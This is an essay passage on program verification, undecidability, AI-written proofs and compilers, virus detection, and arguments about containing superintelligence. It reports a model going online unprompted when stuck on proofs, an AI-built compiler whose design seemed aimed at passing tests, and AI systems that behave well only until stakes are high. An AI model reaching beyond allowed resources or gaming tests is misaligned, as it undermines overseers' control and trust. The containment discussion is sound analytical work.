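Starting from 48 and 18, the pair becomes 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, and the loop stops. A remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so `b` falls at every step. Since `b` is a whole number that never drops below 0, it can't fall forever. A checker only has to confirm that `b` falls and that it stays at or above 0.

The Collatz loop is just as easy to write:

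```
while n > 1:
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    else:
        n = 3 * n + 1
```

If `n` starts at 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The loop has ended for every number tried, but nobody has found a quantity that provably falls at every step. If the loop always ends, the number of remaining steps is such a quantity, but a proof that used it would be assuming that the loop ends. The question was still open in February 2026, when Joseph Myers wrote in the online discussion of *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, 2026) that progress on Collatz-type problems would take at least "a major breakthrough".

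### Termination provers

Programs can often find the falling quantity themselves. Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko developed a method for this, which Microsoft's tool Terminator used. It also handles loops in which no single variable falls at every step:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if choice():
        x = x - 1
    else:
        x = any_number()
        y = y - 1
```

Here `x` may jump up, and `y` may stay the same for a long time. But over any stretch of consecutive steps, at least one of them ends lower than it began. If the stretch includes the second branch, `y` is lower, and otherwise `x` is. Podelski and Rybalchenko proved in 2004 that a finite list of such quantities is enough to show that the loop ends. Terminator starts with an empty list and looks for a stretch of steps over which nothing on the list falls. If it finds one, it tries to find a quantity that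 does fall over that stretch, adds it to the list and looks again. It has a proof once no such stretch remains, but it may search forever.

Vardi (2011), then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, wrote that Terminator had found some very subtle errors in Microsoft software. Vardi argued that it succeeded because most real programs that terminate do so for simple reasons, since programmers almost never think of deep ones. Verification tools therefore need to handle the programs people actually write, and Vardi urged computer scientists to give up their "unsolvability phobia". AI now writes much of the world's new code, and that code could in principle be harder to analyse. But an AI can also write simple loops and state, for each one, the quantity that decreases until the loop ends.

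### Verification by hand

Large proofs about software used to take experts years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a C compiler, among the first major successes of large-scale verification. Its developer, Xavier Leroy, reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about three person-years. The proof guarantees that the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that random testing had exposed more than 325 bugs in C compilers. They spent about six processor-years testing CompCert and found no wrong-code errors in its verified part.

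The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, consists of about 8,700 lines of C. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that designing and writing it took about two person-years and that proving it correct took about 20. The proof ran to roughly 200,000 lines.

These projects needed human experts because the proofs, although they existed, were hard to find and write, not because of undecidability. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis gave another reason to expect verification to fail. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading, discussing and reusing it, and that nobody would do this with long, tedious proofs about programs. Proof assistants removed the need for people to read every line, but until very recently writing the proofs still took experts.

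### Language models that write the proofs

Models were still poor at proving programs correct in 2025. Zhe Ye and colleagues' benchmark *Verina* (2025) contains 189 programming tasks in Lean and tests code, specifications and proofs separately. On a single attempt, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and good specifications for 51.0%, but completed only 3.6% of the proofs.

The results depended heavily on how much of the proof other software could fill in. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write programs that provably met them. Models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny. In Dafny, an automatic solver handles the routine steps, and the programmer mainly supplies loop invariants. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass, much like the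 closed sets of configurations in the busy beaver proofs.

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described the then-new Claude Code as able to complete many complex proof steps on its own but still in need of a human "project manager". By February 2026, Claude needed less help. Tristan Stérin, bbchallenge's founder, gave Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 the 260 lemmas of the Rocq proof that S(4) = 107. It proved 258 of them with no human input beyond the prompt, for an estimated $234. In bbchallenge's earlier test, AI systems had proved 58 of the first 100.

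The published proof was probably in the model's training data. Stérin disguised and shuffled the lemmas, and also blocked web access because the model had gone online in earlier runs when it got stuck. Only four of its proofs matched the originals, although one commenter found that several others were little more than the originals with fewer line breaks. Stérin's other tests used problems whose solutions had never been online. In one, the model proved a tedious lemma that the problem's authors had given up on. In nearly all the tests, people had already designed the overall structure of the proof.

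category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the developers expect that AI agents would now do more than 95% of the work.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented a much bigger project, a collaboration with the company Theorem. It started with Google's OSS-Fuzz, a collection of programs that test open-source libraries by feeding them random inputs and checking for crashes. The project turned these tests into specifications that cover every input under 64 megabytes, and Claude then proved that the compiled programs meet those specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239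 entry points in 123 libraries.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq. At the seL4 project's rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year, that would have taken people 18,000 years of work. The comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because AI-written proofs tend to be wordier and the absence of crashes is a weaker property than the one seL4's developers proved. But the search for proofs exposed hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

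Google DeepMind proved stronger properties of a single product. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the reference implementation of the messaging app Signal's protocol. They show, for example, that past messages stay secret even if an attacker later steals a key. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks. The proofs concern a small program built on Signal's library. They cover only one-to-one conversations and leave out key generation.

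### Writing and judging the specification

Finding proofs made verification expensive, and machines have taken over most of that work. People still have to make sure the proofs are about the right thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) divides this into two tasks that a proof checker can't do: checking that the formal model matches the real program, and checking that the specification expresses what people want.

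Models often fail at both. In one of Tolmach and Klaus's examples, an AI system had to formalize the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The system declared `x` to be a natural number, which made the claim provable because no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. In another test, Claude had to model how the data store Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. It returned roughly the textbook algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored almost 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real program. Asking another model to review the specifications helps only partly. In one study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

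A correct proof about the right program can still leave some bugs undetected. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test of a compression program that came with a proof in Lean. In 105 million runs, the test found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find two bugs outside what the proof covered, including a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program relies on.

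The part people must trust is getting smaller, though. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that proofs about compiled code make it unnecessary to trust the compiler. These proofs still depend on a correct model of the processor and operating system. In the Signal project, the trusted specifications and processor model came to about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the length of the proofs. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications, and the system flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review. The researchers put two historical bugs back into test versions and confirmed that each violated a security theorem. A specification too weak to exclude those bugs would have failed this test.

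Theorem's *lf-lean* aims to reduce the human share further. For some kinds of task, such as translating code between languages, people can write one program that generates a specification for every new case. Theorem reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification.

Undecidability doesn't reserve for people the work of checking that a specification expresses what somebody wants, because that isn't an exact question. The same is true of formal statements in mathematics. Keles expects specifications to work better for a database than for a user interface, because nobody has a formula for a good interface. This limits verification by people as well as machines, since a person who inspects an interface doesn't prove it correct. Whether people should set the standard doesn't depend on who is better at writing specifications.

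### Problems that are decidable but slow

One can still argue that verification may take too long even when it is decidable. A program with only ten 32-bit variables can have 2^320 (about 2 × 10^96) different states. In the worst case, a verifier might have to check a large share of them.

The standard example of a problem that seems to need this kind of search is 3-SAT. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a formula such as

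(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d).

Each bracket, or clause, contains three variables or their negations, and at least one of the three must be true. Here, making `a` and `d` true satisfies the formula. Verifiers use such formulas to check whether any input could make a program break a rule within a given number of steps.

A 3-SAT formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm whose running time grows like 1.618^n, or about 10^21 for 100 variables. Later algorithms reached about 1.307^n, or 4 × 10^11 for 100 variables, which is still exponential. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it, such as one that takes n² or n³ steps, would show that P = NP.

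SAT solvers can handle many industrial formulas with millions of variables, mostly by using conflict-driven clause learning. The solver picks a value for one variable and works out which other values follow. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause that excludes that combination, often ruling out an enormous number of assignments at once. Vardi cited these solvers in 2011 as evidence that NP-complete problems were less intractable than they had seemed in the 1970s.

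The method still fails on some small formulas. One family expresses the claim that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with no two sharing. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning these solvers use needs exponentially many steps to refute it. A person can refute it immediately by counting, and so can a program built to count.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many researchers believed that 3-SAT required exponential time, and in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi stated this as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Under the strong version, SETH, which also covers formulas with longer clauses, no fixed percentage reduction in the exponent of 2^n is achievable across all clause lengths. Researchers used these hypotheses to show that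 many other problems must also be slow to solve.

AI systems refuted both in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens. OpenAI announced its own algorithm on 26 October. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's running time as at most a constant times n × log log n / √(log n). This grows more slowly than n, so it eventually drops below cn for any fixed positive c. Both companies formalized their results in Lean, and two researchers quickly posted simpler proofs.

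The new algorithms will not make verification faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the fastest version is an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number far larger than the about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat conflict-driven clause learning.

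The refutation matters more for arguments about what machines can't do. Undecidability has been proven, but arguments from intractability usually rest on conjectures, and this one was false. P versus NP remains open, so a forecaster can still assume that P ≠ NP. Fortnow expects that settling it will take new techniques that AI won't find on its own, though he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

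Iris van Rooij and colleagues used an intractability argument against human-level AI itself in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They proved, under a standard assumption close to P ≠ NP, that no efficient method can learn from examples to imitate every possible pattern of behaviour even slightly better than chance. Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that human behaviour is structured rather than arbitrary, and that a learning system may succeed by exploiting that structure.

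## Programmers, compiler writers and the full employment theorem

Programmers want their programs to be small and fast as well as correct, and computability theory limits this too. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. An optimizing compiler is also designed to make the result smaller or faster without changing what the program does. No compiler can do this perfectly for every program, and for every optimizing compiler there is a better one. Computer scientists call this the full employment theorem for compiler writers, because it seems to imply that compiler writers will never run out of work.

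### Why there is no perfect compiler

Suppose a compiler always finishes and turns every program into the smallest program with the same behaviour. Take any program `p` and input `x`, and write a new program that runs `p` on `x`, discards anything `p` prints, and then prints "done".

If `p` never stops on `x`, the new program runs forever without printing anything. The smallest program that does this is a single instruction that jumps back to itself, so the perfect compiler must return that instruction. If `p` does stop, the new program prints "done", and the compiler must return something else. Anyone could therefore tell whether `p` stops by looking at the compiler's output. Since no algorithm can decide this for every program, there is no perfect compiler. A language may have several equally short endless loops, but a program can recognise each of them by its text, as Steffen points out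 on a course page about compilers.

It follows that every compiler can be improved. Let C be a compiler that always finishes and never changes what a program does. C must fail to shrink some program Q that runs forever without output to the one-instruction loop, since otherwise C would solve the halting problem. A new compiler can compare its input with Q, return the loop if they match, and otherwise do whatever C does. It is better than C on Q and just as good on everything else. The same argument applies to the new compiler.

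### The name and the missing step

Programmers were making similar arguments online in the 1980s. In the Usenet post *On formally undecidable programs*, Ryan (1988) argued that a perfect compiler is impossible because an optimizer must establish that its output keeps certain properties of its input. He reasoned that this makes the optimizer a theorem prover, and therefore subject to Gödel's theorem.

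University teachers now use the full employment theorem to enliven introductory lectures. In *Introduction to Code Analysis and Optimization*, a set of slides from the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, Pereira tells students that compiler writers "will always have a job to do". Steffen argues that smart compiler writers will provably always be in demand, because nobody can meaningfully automate the improvement of compilers.

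The theorem guarantees only that a better compiler exists, and leaves open who or what will write it. In fact, a machine can do the job. Consider this program, in which `own_text` stands for the program's own text (a standard trick lets a program contain a copy of itself) and `LOOP` for the one-instruction loop:

```
if C(own_text) == LOOP:
    print("done")
else:
    while True:
        pass
```

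If C turned this program into the loop, the program would print "done" instead of running forever. C never changes a program's behaviour, so it must return something else. The program then runs forever without printing anything, and C has failed to shrink it to the loop. A short script can write such a program for any correct compiler, add the check for it, and repeat the process with the improved compiler. The script can continue forever without human help, much as a program can keep adding axioms by Post's method.

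Steffen rightly calls improvements of this kind useless, since nobody needs a compiler that recognises one contrived program after another. But the theorem guarantees only these improvements. It doesn't rule out useful improvements running out, or machines finding them all.

Useful improvements may also be worth too little to pay for. Pereira's slides quote an estimate by Todd Proebsting that better compilers speed up programs by only about 4% a year, which doubles their speed every 18 years. Hardware was improving by about 60% a year. He suggested that researchers might do better working on other things, such as programmer productivity. The slides also reproduce messages about openings for compiler engineers at Apple, Arm and IBM, which are much better evidence of job prospects than the theorem.

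### Problems with no fastest program

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, so improvement can be endless even for a single problem. As Weisstein states the theorem in *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem*, there is a computable yes-or-no question about x for which any algorithm that takes time T(x) can be replaced by one that takes time O(ln T(x)), meaning at most a constant times the logarithm of T(x). Ignoring the constants, an input that takes one program 2^1000 steps might take a second program about 1,000 steps and a third about 10. The running time never reaches zero because each speed-up applies only to sufficiently large inputs, and each later speed-up requires larger inputs.

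No algorithm can produce this whole series of faster programs, so there is no equivalent here of the script that improves compilers. But people would have an advantage only if they could find the faster programs without following an algorithm, and Lucas and Penrose failed to show that people can do this. Blum also constructed the problem specially for the proof, and nobody needs it solved.

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a program that is as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, for many problems that people need solved. It works whenever solutions are easy to check, as they are when factoring a number. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time, and checks whatever they produce. But the constant factor can be huge, because a program 1,000 bits long gets only about one step in every 2^1000. Programmers are paid to reduce such factors, which computability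 theory ignores.

### Matrix multiplication

The search for a better method can also come to an end. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the entries are blocks of numbers, so applying it to blocks within blocks reduces the total to about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power that any method can achieve, up to arbitrarily small margins. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries.

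Many researchers hoped that ω, the matrix multiplication exponent, was exactly 2. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans of Caltech told Quanta Magazine (2021). By then progress had become very slow. The best upper bound fell from 2.371866 in 2023 to 2.371339 in 2025. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered it to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (August 2026). They reformulated the optimization problem so that they could adjust about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000, and designed a new algorithm to solve it. This produced about 60% of the gain, and Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve produced the rest by refining their algorithm.

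Within weeks, OpenAI's AI proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an independent proof that constructs the algorithms explicitly. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. If some algorithm beat 9/4, repeated use of it would shrink networks that test whether the words in a list are all different, until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI formalized the value of ω in Lean.

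*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) is a blog post from the next day. Aaronson was more surprised by the lower bound than by the value, because he had never expected proving that ω exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving that P ≠ NP. On 24 November OpenAI also settled, up to small factors, how many basic linear operations are needed to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The answer for N data points is about N × √(log N), compared with about N × log N for the standard method from the 1960s.

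Neither people nor machines can now improve the exponent of matrix multiplication. They can still get closer to it, because Pass's construction gives an algorithm with exponent 9/4 + γ for every positive γ. This is another endless series of improvements, and a formula generates it. Maier notes that little has changed in practice, because the exponent describes how the number of operations grows for enormous matrices. Engineers still have work making multiplication fast at ordinary sizes on each new chip.

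### Optimizations found by machines

Machines have been finding optimizations for decades. Henry Massalin's 1987 superoptimizer tried sequences of processor instructions in order of length until one gave the right results. It found a four-instruction way to compute whether a number is positive, negative or zero without jumps. Such a search doesn't conflict with the full employment theorem, because a sequence without jumps always stops and there are only finitely many sequences of each length. The search is difficult because the number of sequences grows so quickly with length. With 40 instructions to choose from, there are 2.6 million sequences of length four and 1.7 × 10^19 of length twelve.

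AlphaEvolve searches for better programs without trying every possible one. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind (2025) described it as particularly helpful where people can measure progress clearly. According to Google Cloud, a scheduling method AlphaEvolve found recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, work that had previously taken people months.

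In *Magellan* (January 2026), Chen, Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to the compiler framework LLVM itself. They concentrated on inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Copying can make a program longer, but it often allows further simplifications. Finding the best set of calls to replace is NP-hard, so compilers use rules of thumb that engineers have refined over decades. After a day and a half, the system had a rule that made a large Google program 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. The new rule had 143 lines of code and the old one 2,115, although the old one also serves other purposes.

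Making programs faster was harder. A search from scratch stalled at a rule that left the test program 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule did. A newer language model, also starting from scratch, had not beaten LLVM after about a week. But when Chen and colleagues started the newer model from the older one's best rule, it found one that made the program 0.61% faster than LLVM's did. LLVM checks that each replacement is legal before applying the rule, so a bad rule could make a program slow or large but not incorrect. Nobody therefore had to solve an undecidable problem. People still chose the test programs and whether to optimize for size or speed.

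*AI-PROPELLER* (Ananda, Gupta and Grossman, 2026) applied AlphaEvolve to another late stage of optimization, arranging code across function boundaries in programs that existing tools had already heavily optimized.

AI agents can also write whole compilers. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes giving the task to 16 agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build the Linux operating system's kernel for three processor families. But even with all its optimizations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC, a standard compiler, does with all optimizations off.

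Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and the agents' working environment, because agents given a faulty test solve the wrong problem. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux kernel, he had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler compile the rest, so each agent could look for faults in different files.

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the result and said it resembled "a competent textbook implementation", though some design choices seemed aimed at passing tests rather than at building general abstractions (quoted in Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). He concluded that design and judgment would matter more as AI took over implementation. He was assessing a system from February 2026 and did not base his conclusion on a theorem.

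### Knowing what a program is for

A broader version of the employment argument covers all programmers. In this version, AI can't replace them because they have to check that a program does what its users want, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can always do this.

*This tiny piece of math prevents perfect coding agents*, an online essay from 2026, draws a more modest conclusion from the same theorem. Its example is a program that assigns chores to three roommates according to four rules, such as giving priority to whoever has done the fewest chores. The program passes all 12 tests, but in a nine-week simulation it gives Alice 28 chores, Bob 26 and Cara only 9, mainly because Cara is unavailable from Monday to Wednesday. The essay attributes the tests' failure to catch this to Rice's theorem.

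Undecidability has little to do with this failure, though. Whether the program shares chores evenly over nine weeks is decidable, and running the simulation settled it. The tests missed the problem because none checked the overall totals. Nobody had defined fairness either. Perhaps Cara should catch up later in the week, or perhaps someone who is often away should do less. Even with a perfect checker, the roommates would have to decide what counts as fair.

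The essay concedes that human reviewers could easily have missed the problem and that people face the same mathematical limit. It explicitly denies that this makes humans irreplaceable. Programmers have never had a general method for checking that a program does what it is meant to do. They have always tested, reviewed and repaired particular programs, and shipped many with bugs, so a machine wouldn't need such a method to replace them. The essay still contrasts people, who learn from a failure like this one, with AI agents, which start each conversation relatively fresh. That may be a weakness of current systems, but it doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

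### How much programming people still do

In July 2026, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig into Rust in 11 days. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, but a translation is unusually easy to test, because one can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results.

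Evidence from ordinary work is more mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence that quality held up, although companies reverse only the mistakes they notice. Developers who must produce more changes can also split their work into smaller ones.

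According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Such a gap can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, a 180% increase. If everything else takes as long as before, each release needs 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77%, of the original time, so the same team can produce 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time at all, the team could produce only about 56% more. The 36% is chosen to fit, and the real causes may differ, but any step that AI doesn't speed up, such as testing or waiting for a manager's approval, would have this effect, whether or not it involves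 an undecidable problem.

AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Rice's theorem can't explain why the figure was 88% rather than 30% or 100%, because it applies equally to code written by people and machines and contains no estimate of how often a reviewer will be needed. It also can't predict the trend, since the theorem has been the same since 1953, while the share of code that people write themselves has fallen sharply in the last few years.

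Several other explanations are plausible, and they lead to different forecasts. If people step in because the models still make mistakes, their share should fall as models improve. Carlini's experiments fit this pattern. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could build Linux. If people step in because they only work out what they want after seeing a first version, their share may fall more slowly. If a company requires a person to approve every change, people's share could stay at 100% however good the models become.

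The 88% figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it counts a developer who rewrote half of a change the same as one who typed a single sentence of guidance. Figures on how long people spend on each change and what they do in that time would be more informative.

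## Deciding whether an AI system is safe

Reviewers of ordinary code changes mostly look for unintentional mistakes. Reviewers of an AI system's safety must also consider that the program may behave well only until the stakes are high, so their task is more like detecting computer viruses. No algorithm can detect viruses perfectly, so some forty years of virus detection provide evidence about how people and machines share an undecidable task.

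### Virus detection since Cohen's theorem

In 1984 Fred Cohen, then a graduate student at the University of Southern California, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered. Suppose that `is_virus` always tells correctly whether a program is a virus. Cohen's counterexample does the opposite of what `is_virus` predicts:

```
if not is_virus(own_text):
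    infect_other_programs()
```

This program infects nothing if `is_virus` returns True for it and spreads if `is_virus` returns False, so `is_virus` is wrong either way. Cohen noted that complete isolation would fully protect a computer, but that users would rarely accept it. In 2000, David Chess and Steve White of IBM showed that perfect detection can be impossible even for a single known virus, if the virus can change its form in enough ways.

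An antivirus industry grew anyway, because customers would buy detectors that made mistakes. The first scanners searched files for signatures, short sequences of bytes that analysts picked by hand from known viruses. By 1994 Jeffrey Kephart and William Arnold at IBM had a program that picked them automatically. In 2001 Matthew Schultz and colleagues at Columbia University trained a classifier that caught 98% of malicious programs it had not seen before, while signatures caught 34%. The classifier also flagged 6% of harmless programs. By 2018 a classifier that Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth published with their EMBER dataset caught about 93% of malicious files and flagged fewer than one harmless file in a thousand. Detection rates tend to fall in use as attackers adapt.

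Even a classifier with a low error rate leaves work for people. If a company scans a million files and 1,000 of them are malicious, a classifier with EMBER's error rates catches about 930, misses 70 and raises up to 1,000 false alarms, which people have to separate from the real ones. But people can't examine every file. The testing institute AV-TEST has registered more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, and spending an hour on each would take over 56,000 analysts.

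Analysts concentrate on new methods of attack and on files that automated systems can't classify, though AI has begun to review those files too. In August 2025 Microsoft reported testing Project Ire, an AI agent, on nearly 4,000 files that its automated systems had left for expert review. Almost nine in ten of the files the agent flagged were malicious, but it caught only about a quarter of all the malicious files in the test. Cohen's theorem that no program can detect every virus without error held in both 1994 and 2025, so it can't explain why the analysts' share of the work changed.

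### A moral choice built on the halting problem

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) applies similar mathematics to moral decisions. In the trolley problem, someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another. The paper modifies the problem so that exactly one choice is right.

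In the final version, an engineer who may not be trustworthy delivers software for a railway switch. The software may contain a hidden instruction that, after some sequence of input signals, sends a train onto a track where people are working. A robot has the complete source code and unlimited time. It should release the engineer and let her install the software if it is harmless, and keep her in custody otherwise. The robot has all the relevant information and no chance is involved, but no algorithm makes the right choice for every program she might deliver.

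This remains true even if the engineer guarantees that her software always responds quickly. For any program `p` and input `x`, she could write switch software that responds to a signal of n symbols by running `p` on `x` for n steps. If `p` stops within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workers, and otherwise it does nothing. The software always finishes in time roughly proportional to the signal's length. Some signal causes an accident if and only if `p` eventually stops on `x`, so a method that could always tell whether such software is safe would solve the halting problem.

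Englert and colleagues make no claim about whether a human guard would do better, and they allow that such cases may be rare and contrived. The railway example also treats two decisions as one, when in practice the railway could decline the software and still let the engineer go. In their military version, a drone has to decide whether hijackers control the software of a convoy of self-driving vehicles, and use deadly force if they do. That dilemma is harder to avoid because doing nothing may also lead to deaths.

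Englert and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop autonomous weapons. Undecidability alone doesn't support this, since a soldier could misjudge the convoy too, but they also argue that such weapons make it hard to hold anyone responsible. They worry that a government might use their own theorem to excuse a war crime as "provably unavoidable". That would be a bad excuse, because the fact that every algorithm fails on some program doesn't mean a particular weapon had to fail in a particular case. The rules they recommend for AI systems include protected logs, a registered legal custodian, and a machine-checkable proof from the producer that the software meets its specification.

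*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws the much broader conclusion from the halting problem that machines cannot predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. Termination provers show that machines can do this for many algorithms. People, too, often don't know in advance whether they will ever reach a decision.

### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known argument of this kind concerns superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than the best human minds. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, consider a function `harm(R, D)` that always tells correctly whether program `R`, given input `D`, will harm people. They then construct this program:

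```
def halt_harm(T, I):
    run(T, I)      # sealed off from the outside world
    harm_people()
```

This proof is the same as the one about the refund limit, with harm to people in place of an overpayment. The call `harm(halt_harm, (T, I))` would return True exactly if `T` stops on `I`, so the function `harm` cannot exist.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to spreadsheet macros as much as to superintelligence. To connect it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any Turing machine, may receive any program as input, and has some operation that harms people. These assumptions aren't quite enough, because a system could simulate arbitrary programs without the result ever triggering the harmful operation. In `halt_harm`, the result triggers that operation because somebody wrote the program that way.

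Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly. A control strategy must stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm, and must let it act in all other cases. Leaving the machine switched off would meet only the first condition. They also discuss complete isolation, which would protect people but give up the machine's benefits. The theorem therefore rules out only containment that never blocks a harmless action, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests.

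The published version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* also concedes that the best achievable outcome in practice is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", a passage missing from the 2016 preprint. In the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the co-author Iyad Rahwan says that the paper's result makes the containment algorithm "unusable". But virus scanners are usable with much higher error rates. A missed superintelligence might do far more damage than a missed virus, so even a tiny error rate could be too high, but that is a judgment about the stakes, not about computability.

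The 2021 paper illustrates the difficulty with about 40 five-state busy beaver candidates that nobody had proved to run forever. In 2024, the bbchallenge collaboration finished determining which five-state machines halt.

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that developers need to predict the behaviour of particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and that they could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle. CSER still called the unintended consequences of complex programs "a great potential source of risk", and did not suggest that advanced AI would be easy to predict in practice.

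The same reply works against a more recent argument. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (April 2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably.

### Properties that Rice's theorem does not cover

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024) disputes this in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, but Fox thinks intelligence also depends on how the program computes it. A chatbot that took a year over each reply would seem less intelligent than one that gave the same replies at once. If speed is part of the definition, Rice's theorem doesn't apply, and nobody can say whether intelligence is decidable until somebody defines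 it exactly.

Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but acknowledges that properties outside its scope can still be undecidable. For example, the theorem doesn't cover whether a program stops after an even number of steps, because that depends on how long the program runs. But anyone who could decide this could also decide whether the program stops at all, by testing it once as written and once with an extra step added at the start. One of the tests would give a "yes" if the program stops, and neither would if it runs forever.

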